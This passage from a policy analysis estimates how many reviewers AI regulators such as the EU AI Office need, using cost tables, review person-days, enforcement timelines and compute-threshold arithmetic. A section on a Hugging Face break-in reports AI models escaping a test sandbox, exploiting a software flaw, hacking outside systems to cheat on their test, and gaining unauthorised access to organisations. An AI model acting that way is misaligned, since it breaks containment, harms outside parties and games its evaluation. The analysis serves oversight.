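| Part of the full version | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
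| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing | About $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

At $350,000 per person, the money for developing evaluations and standards would pay for about 70 people, and the money for monitoring and running evaluations would pay for about 39. Skilled people are by far the larger expense, since IFP budgets for computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. Running evaluations takes many people because they have to try different setups and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, for example to see whether the model failed because the question was faulty.

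A minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

IFP wrote the estimate to persuade Congress and the administration to give the centre more money, so it had a reason to define the tasks broadly. The full version includes work that a regulator reviewing filings could leave out, such as analysing foreign AI projects with intelligence agencies. Some assumptions lower the total, though, because the flat salary understates the cost of senior engineers. The total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a filing, but the cost per employee is more useful. If a reviewer has 200 working days a year for filings, each day costs about $1,750.

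A regulator should expect to keep paying for new tests, although tests of a fixed body of knowledge may last longer. IFP also expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would let the centre move staff from building tests to running them, but METR's experience suggests otherwise. METR published its method for measuring time horizons in March 2025. By mid-2026 it had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models it tested. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

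### Person-days per filing

METR's three document reviews lasted about 50, 16 and 37 working days. If a "small team" means three people who each spend half their time on the review, the reviews took roughly 75, 24 and 56 person-days. Each dealt with sabotage or automated AI research, which is only part of what a model report must cover.

The study by Stelling and colleagues is a starting point for estimating how long it takes to review the framework. If a scorer spends half an hour on each criterion and two reviewers each spend another ten minutes on it, checking 65 criteria takes about seven person-days. Judging the quality of the commitments would take longer.

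The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for a capability test for most risks and methods, including time to adapt the test, fix errors and analyse the results. With one engineer and one specialist, that is 40 person-days per risk, or 160 for all four risks.

The other figures below are rough judgements about three levels of review. The first is reading the documents and asking questions. The second also includes repeating the tests for one risk, and the third includes repeating them for all four risks.

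| Task | Documents only | One risk retested | Four risks retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Capability evidence on paper | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| New capability tests | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Security | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Overall argument, questions to the provider and written decision | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total person-days** | **50** | **135** | **325** |

Reviewing one filing would therefore take about 50 to 325 person-days, or roughly $90,000 to $570,000 at IFP's cost per employee. The hypothetical office's 100 days would be enough for a careful reading and some testing, but not for a full retest of even one risk alongside the rest of the review. Fifty person-days is probably too few for a review as thorough as METR's, which may have taken more than that for a single kind of risk.

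These totals assume that the provider cooperates, suitable tests already exist and people do all the reading without AI tools. They leave out computing, legal work, investigations and reports of serious incidents, which arrive separately.

Reading a company's framework for the first time, learning how its systems work and arranging secure access to them are mostly one-off tasks. Reviewing annual changes to the framework should take less time. The regulator has to assess capabilities, safeguards and the overall argument again for each new model and, to a lesser extent, for each six-monthly update. It also has to repeat security checks, but one inspection may cover several models that the company stores in the same way. A regulator can use the same new test for every company until models outgrow it.

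Suppose each provider releases one new model a year and updates its report once. If the update takes half as long to review as the first report, not counting time spent on the framework, the middle level of review requires about 200 person-days per provider, or one reviewer working full-time for a year. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, which would require 5 to 15 reviewers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. If the AI Office had to give 100 of them a first review at the middle level in one year, it would need about 68 reviewers.

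## How many people AI regulators have and what they have done

The AI Office could not supply 68 reviewers. Its AI Safety unit, which would do most of the reviewing, has about 40 people, and they have other duties.

### Staff at the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months after it began work, the office had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's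 *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The AI Office seems to have missed that target, growing by roughly 15 people instead of 35. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

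Two more counts date from late July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The safety unit, which evaluates models, had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit together had 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If both figures are right, the compliance unit had 35. Virkkunen's "over 40" is slightly too high to fit these figures. A few people may have left between the counts, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or experts on loan from national governments.

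The difference between 140 and 71 matters more than those few people. About half of the office's staff work in its other units, on matters such as robotics and AI innovation, so the total of 140 overstates how many people enforce the Act.

The two enforcement units have also gained work. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its staff also have to read what arrives through the separate channels it has opened for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for businesses worried about a model they depend on.

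In July 2026 the European Commission advertised about 40 more posts for the two units, to be filled during 2027, which would bring the units to about 111 people. The posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists. But under the recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on the EU's next budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel them.

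The contracts last one year at first and six years at most. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, however, calls for "permanent personnel". If AI reviewers take as long to learn the job as patent examiners did, the office will lose many of them soon after they become good at it.

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised the same number for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so Voss's figure is more a demand for equal treatment than an estimate of how many people the work requires. Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts, the units will have a little over half as many people as Voss wanted.

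### Why the office struggles to hire

Salaries in the office's 2025 job advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to compete.

Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out American, British and Chinese researchers. They must also know two EU languages and pass a standard selection test for contract staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says the pool of European AI experts is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

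Transformer also reports pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities in hiring. But in a vacancy notice, the European Commission (2025) reserved no posts for any nationality and promised to choose on merit, though it encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden. Baneth doubts that a fixed quota exists and suspects an unstated political wish for diversity. Such a wish could still slow a decision between two good candidates.

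Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The office closed applications for its lead scientific adviser in December 2024. In autumn 2025 that post was still empty, and the safety unit had no head. By the end of July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

The office has had some success recruiting. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two of its staff left for employers like these in 2025.

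### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its institute in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. A year later, the EU's entire safety unit was at most half the size of the institute's 2025 technical staff.

The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than ordinary civil-service salaries and hires people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

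This is good evidence that a government can hire AI experts if it changes its own rules. It is weaker evidence that every government could, because London already has many AI researchers, including some of the Europeans the Commission would like to hire. A small country without such a labour market would find it harder to copy the institute.

The institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or fine one that refuses. In 2026 the AI Office was about to receive those powers but had less of a reputation. Anthropic at first gave the EU no access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might be giving access only to the best outside testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the UK institute and its proven record (The Parliament Magazine's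 *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

Law was guessing at Anthropic's motives, and the company later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September, after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access, so it depends less on a developer's good opinion, but it still needs people who can use that access.

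### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, three weeks after the Commission received its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, confirms that they went out that week.

More than 30 companies received requests, but most of the requests seem to have been about copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. An official with no technical training could have identified these developers by checking which summaries and replies were missing. Judging whether a published summary was detailed enough would take more skill, and Euractiv had earlier found that many developers disclosed very little.

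The safety questions went to a smaller group, whose size the Commission has not disclosed. Virkkunen said the Commission did not need to write to every provider because it had already talked closely with some of them. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

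These questions covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

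The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission was not known to have compelled an evaluation of a model, ordered changes to one or imposed a fine.

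Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office can't enforce the law. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and only then risks a fine for not replying. A fine for inadequate safety would take much longer. How the office handles unsatisfactory replies will be a better test, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of the bank's problems but didn't act on them effectively.

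Several campaign groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission steps up enforcement if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including how much compute they used, so even the blunt part of the Act would need some supervisory capacity.

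### The Hugging Face break-in

Many of these questions stem from an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its own models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

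It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly" excludes this activity and that its drafters never imagined models escaping from tests. He thinks it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

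A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews anonymously that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might also treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

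The Commission's position is appealing, since a company should not escape responsibility for harming outsiders just because it was running a test. But this position makes the exemption depend on the test's result. If two developers used the same poor containment, only the one whose model got out would come under the Act, and only after the damage was done. OpenAI may have a further argument against being fined for what happened in July, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers days after the break-in.

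More staff would not have closed this gap, because the law did not allow regulators to inspect OpenAI's test environment. Additional engineers might help now by finding out how the models escaped and whether the same weakness affects the models OpenAI sells in the EU, which the Act covers.

The AI Office also has to know that an incident occurred. Both companies disclosed their incidents. In October Virkkunen discussed such incidents with the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, and some of the experts feared that many more go unreported. An inspector in Gujarat could find a polluting factory by driving to it, but an escape from a test may leave traces only in the records of the developer and of a victim who doesn't recognise the attacker.

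Other laws cover some of the same conduct more simply. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Applying a ban on unauthorised access to computers does not require anyone to decide whether a developer reduced its risks adequately, although the plaintiff may still have to show that a company is responsible for what its model did. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

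### National authorities in the EU

National governments, which enforce most of the rules on AI systems, have been slower to prepare than the Commission. Each had to appoint its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. Some countries may have chosen an authority that was not yet listed, so the count measures administrative delay better than it measures how many countries had nobody working on AI.

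The EU has since given regulators more time for the hardest part of the AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. But the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

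A small national authority can check the chatbot duty by opening the chatbot and looking for the notice. It will need much more expertise to decide whether the maker of a hiring system has managed the risk of discrimination. The delay gives governments time to recruit, but they will compete with the AI Office for many of the same people, and most will have less money to offer.

### The United States

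The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot punish a company for refusing.

The history of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded, shows why a regulator's independence is part of its capacity. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it a new mission with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness, and he did not need Congress to change a law. A new administration is entitled to change the institute's priorities, and testing for national-security risks is still useful safety work. But even with a larger budget, experts cannot be a dependable check on developers if a minister can redirect them whenever their findings become inconvenient.

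The states have created more legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and normally report any critical safety incident to it within 15 days. The office mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

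California can administer much of this law with few AI experts. Officials can check whether a framework is on a company's website, whether a summary has arrived and whether a report was late. They do not have to approve the framework or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Enforcement is harder when a developer publishes a framework but does not follow it, because the attorney general would need people who could compare the company's promises with its technical records. A vague promise would also be difficult to enforce.

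The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on in December 2025 assigns supervision to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its examiners and lawyers know how to question a regulated company, but they may not know how to test an AI model. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet.

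### Can the EU's safety unit review the filings it receives?

The AI Office has the most demanding filings to review, so its workload is the most useful to calculate. That workload depends on how many days the safety unit can spend on filings and how many the filings require.

In a low estimate, the unit has 36 people, of whom 22 are technical reviewers. Each spends 80 days a year on filings, which gives the unit:

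22 reviewers × 80 days = 1,760 days

In a high estimate, it has 40 people, of whom 32 are technical reviewers who each spend 150 days on filings:

32 reviewers × 150 days = 4,800 days

The staff counts come from the figures for 2026, and the other numbers are assumptions. The low estimate is 80 days out of the about 200 that a person works each year, because the Commission's recruitment notice also expects technology specialists to develop tests, investigate violations, follow the industry and negotiate with companies. If four of them spent half their time for a year on an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they would use 400 days.

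The calculation uses the earlier estimates that a filing takes 50 person-days to review on paper, 135 if reviewers also retest one risk, and 325 if they retest all four. It assumes that reviewers assess each company's framework once a year and that each model needs one later update, which takes half as long to review as the original report, not counting the framework. It covers 5 to 15 providers, the range that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected.

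| Filings in a year | Documents only | One risk retested | Four risks retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 providers, one new model each | 360 days | 990 days | 2,400 days |
| 15 providers, one new model each | 1,090 days | 2,960 days | 7,200 days |
| 15 providers, three new models each | 3,110 days | 8,590 days | 21,150 days |

With five providers, the unit could retest every model for one risk even under the low estimate of its staff time, and for all four risks under the high estimate. Anyone who expects the Act to cover only a handful of companies can therefore reasonably think the present unit is nearly large enough.

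If 15 providers have one model each, how much the unit could retest depends on the staff estimate. With 4,800 days, it could retest one risk for every model. With 1,760, it could do only about 60% of that work, slightly less than the two-thirds of filings that the office in the hypothetical deterrence example had to review to make honest reporting worthwhile. Assigning half of the posts planned for 2027 to technical reviewers in this unit would close the gap, since 20 people with 80 days each would add 1,600 days and bring the total to 3,360.

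If those providers each released three new models a year, the unit could not retest even one risk for every model under either estimate. It could read every document and do some testing if it had 4,800 days, but it could not finish the reading in 1,760. Ordinary competition could lead developers to release models this often, so they could overload the unit without breaking any rule. Some new models may be similar enough to earlier ones to need less review, so the bottom row is probably too high for minor releases.

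If each of the UK institute's 90 technical staff spent 80 days on filings, they would provide 7,200 days of work. That would be just enough to retest all four risks for 15 providers with one new model each, but the institute would have to give up much of its research.

A compute notice requires far less work. At the five days assumed in the invented example, notices for all 45 models in the bottom row would take 225 days of work, slightly more than one full-time employee does in a year. The AI Office could give most of that work to its compliance unit and reserve its engineers for doubtful figures and unreported models.

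## How simple thresholds work in practice

A regulator can check a compute notice in five days only if the provider has counted correctly and accepts the consequences. Supporters of blunt rules sometimes say that they enforce themselves, because anyone can see whether a company is above or below a threshold. Two thresholds already in use, one based on users and one on training compute, are a way to test that claim.

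### Users and risks under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains both a blunt threshold and a detailed duty. The Commission designates any platform or search engine that reaches at least 45 million people in the EU in an average month, about a tenth of the population. Designation depends on size and does not imply wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*), but it brings heavier duties, such as independent audits and access to data for researchers. Designated companies must also assess the risks that arise from how their services are built and used (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*) and reduce those risks.

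| Event | Date | Months since the law entered into force |
|---|---|---|
| The DSA enters into force | November 2022 | 0 |
| First 19 designations | April 2023 | 5 |
| First formal proceedings, against X | December 2023 | 13 |
| First fine, against X, for breaching transparency duties | December 2025 | 37 |
| First fine for a poor risk assessment, against Temu | May 2026 | 42 |

The first designations came about ten weeks after the deadline for platforms to publish their user numbers. Officials could do much of the work of designation by reading the published figures. The first decision on the risk duties came more than three years later.

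The gap exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because a designation only records a company's size, while a fine requires an investigation, preliminary findings and a chance for the company to reply, whatever rule it broke. The risk duties also applied only from August 2023, and the Commission did not designate the shopping platform Temu until May 2024. It fined Temu 19 months after opening proceedings. A fairer test would compare how long it takes to fine a company for hiding its user numbers with how long it takes to fine one for a poor risk assessment, but the Commission has not fined anyone for hiding user numbers.

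The case against X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to a fair test, because the Commission opened proceedings on transparency and risk at the same time. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes the transparency breaches, which included a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users and an advertising archive that outsiders could not use reliably. The Commission took two years to decide that part of the case. It was still investigating X's risk duties in January 2026, when it extended its investigation of X's recommender systems and opened another into the AI tool Grok, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The risk duties were therefore slower to enforce, but the transparency duties also required a long investigation.

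Staffing doesn't explain all of the delay. Virkkunen promised more than 200 people to enforce the DSA, and Christoph notes that the team could draw on years of experience with competition law.

### How the Commission proved that Temu's assessment was inadequate

The Temu case also shows that a regulator can enforce a detailed duty when it has its own evidence of the harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy chargers and baby toys on the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market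 surveillance authorities supplied further data.

The Commission could then show, without reconstructing Temu's whole analysis, that the company had underestimated the danger. It hired product testers, who already knew how to test a charger. The fine was only the EU's second non-compliance decision under its digital law (MLex, *Temu fined €200m under digital law in second EU non-compliance decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission also fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

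An AI regulator could copy this method for harms that an ordinary customer can produce. It could buy a subscription, ask a chatbot for dangerous help and compare the answers with the provider's report. It could also criticise a report that cites general research on language models instead of tests of the provider's own model. The method works less well for a risk such as a model escaping human control, because an ordinary subscription would not give testers the access they need.

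### Disputes over the user count

The user threshold has also caused disputes. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells both its own goods and those of other merchants, argued that only customers who saw the other merchants' offers should count. By its calculation that was about 30 million of the more than 83 million people who used the site. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count them all, because Zalando could not tell which customers had seen those offers. Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose systemic risks, and lost in November 2025.

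Zalando waited more than two years for its judgment and had to meet the heavier duties in the meantime, because a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a designation. The court also made the company bear the consequences of its poor records. This helps a small regulator, because companies gain little by prolonging a case or keeping poor records.

A company that reports a number just below the threshold is harder to deal with. In 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users, and the Commission began checking that figure. To challenge such a figure, officials need access to the company's data or a good way to estimate its user numbers from outside.

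Designated companies pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their own supervision. Designating a company under the threshold therefore brings the Commission money as well as work, whereas the AI Office cannot recover the cost of supervising general-purpose models. But the fee also depends on how the Commission counts users. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set the counting method in a different kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

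### How a provider counts training compute

The compute threshold in the AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute towards it. A provider should estimate the total before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider sends no notice but has to keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life.

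For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to learn from it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The developer also has the model generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text and trains on the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

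| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary text | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the synthetic text it kept | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text it kept | 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text it discarded | 2 × 100 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **11.6 × 10^24** |

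The total is 1.16 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Without the discarded text it would be 9.8 × 10^24, which is below. The guidelines count discarded text because the developer had to generate all of it to select the best. But they exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. By publishing its synthetic text, the developer could perhaps bring its total down to 9.6 × 10^24 and avoid the notification without changing the model.

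The simple formula is also easy to misapply to some designs. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. An official who used the full trillion in the formula would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold. Using the 50 billion gives the right figure, about 6 × 10^24, which is well below the threshold. The official therefore needs to know enough about the model's design to choose the right parameter count, even though the arithmetic is simple.

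### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The notice is short. The provider reports its compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate, including any approximations. An official can check that both items are there. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A public list helps a small office because competitors and researchers can point out missing models.

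The work becomes much harder when a provider argues that its model should not count. The provider can submit test results, forecasts and details of the model's design to show that it does not match the most advanced models. The European Commission must consider the evidence and give reasons for its decision. Before rejecting the argument, it must send the provider a draft of the decision and let the provider respond.

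The guidelines limit the Commission's work on rebuttals in two ways. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, so a weak argument can't delay them. Providers also can't escape classification by promising safeguards, which belong in the risk assessment, so the Commission has to judge only what the model can do. If that takes as long as reading the capability evidence in a model report, each rebuttal would take about 20 person-days. Thirty rebuttals a year would take 600 person-days, a third of the safety unit's time under the low estimate.

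Providers may submit many rebuttals if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The standard is "most advanced", and a model just above the threshold falls further behind the leading models each year, which gives its provider a better argument that it doesn't meet that standard.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and its number of business users. Designation lets the Commission include models that the threshold misses, but it requires the expert judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after each refusal.

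### What the compute count misses

Training compute is a poor guide to capability that a model gains in other ways. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists several, including letting a model reason for longer before it answers and distilling a large, strong model into a smaller one. The longer reasoning happens after training, so its compute isn't counted. In distillation, the smaller model learns from the larger one, but the guidelines exclude the compute that trained the larger one. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then train a much smaller one that has many of the same abilities but falls well below the 10^25 threshold.

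Companies that modify someone else's model have a separate threshold. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

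The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that institutions have quickly changed a model's capabilities in important ways using modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. A company could also remove a model's safeguards this way without becoming responsible for a model report. Because of the one-third threshold, the AI Office doesn't have to process reports on thousands of harmless adaptations, but it also misses a few dangerous ones.

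If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Whether a given modification exceeds the cutoff can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed.

### Checking a declared figure

In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the EU to verify providers' claims. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter. According to Uuk's summary of it, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

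An engineer can check a declaration against hardware records with a second formula from the guidelines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose the developer in the example used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 66 days to train on ordinary text. The guidelines list the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the training compute is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the developer's figure. At 45% it is 10.2 × 10^24, which is over the threshold before counting any synthetic text. An auditor could confirm the number of chips and the dates from invoices, but would need the run's technical logs and someone who understands them to determine the utilisation.

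The guidelines allow providers a 30% margin of error. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 11.7 × 10^24. Because its estimate is below the threshold, it sends no notice, and the Commission may never see the figure. Most providers must keep a record of their compute, which the AI Office can request, but the office first has to suspect that the estimate needs checking.

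A dishonest provider could also label part of its training as work that doesn't count toward the threshold, such as safety testing, exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. All of this work runs on the same chips as training, so an invoice can't show what the chips were used for.

With little effort, a regulator can still narrow down which companies to check. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s can perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a clerk with a reliable list of a company's chips could rule out most small developers. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 100 times the threshold in a year, so its chip count doesn't show whether any particular model crossed it. But the leading developers' main models are so far above the threshold that a regulator can tell the law covers them without an exact figure. Verification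 therefore matters most for companies near the threshold.

Finding unreported models from outside takes more skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware used to train it, when the developer discloses these details. Otherwise, it infers compute from the model's test scores. Image and video models have no standard tests, so its researchers had to examine the leading services one by one. A government could use such estimates to decide which providers to question, but a provider would easily find fault with the estimates in court.

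### Keeping the number up to date

Someone also has to decide when the threshold is out of date. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which is simpler than passing a new law. In July 2025 it planned to brief EU countries on an update. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

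That October, the Commission's research arm published six studies on regulating these models, including one on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, it still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

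The delay was partly political. A higher compute threshold frees some companies from expensive duties, so each company has a reason to argue over where to set it. The research also needs people who understand how compute relates to capability, though a few experts can do this work for the whole industry.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. California counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer in the example would need almost nine times as much compute before California's law covered its model. The revenue test also helps a state with few engineers, because companies already keep audited accounts. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but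 the updates need the legislature's approval.

### How the threshold sets the workload

For every model that crosses the EU's threshold, the regulator may receive a notice, a model report and later updates. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. That count is probably too low by now, because in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

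Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a 90% confidence range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If tens of models joined Epoch AI's 33 during 2026, the total would already be much of the way to 103 with two years left, so a figure above 100 seems likely.

Reviewing 103 to 306 models at the middle level, where reviewers retest one risk, would take about 14,000 to 41,000 person-days over several years. Checking their compute notices would take about 500 to 1,500 person-days. The number of full reviews should be lower, because some providers will win their rebuttals, some models will never reach the EU market, and others will be no riskier than models their providers have already assessed. Still, a legislature that fixes a compute threshold and a staff budget in the same year can expect the number of models above the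 threshold to grow beyond what the budgeted staff can review.

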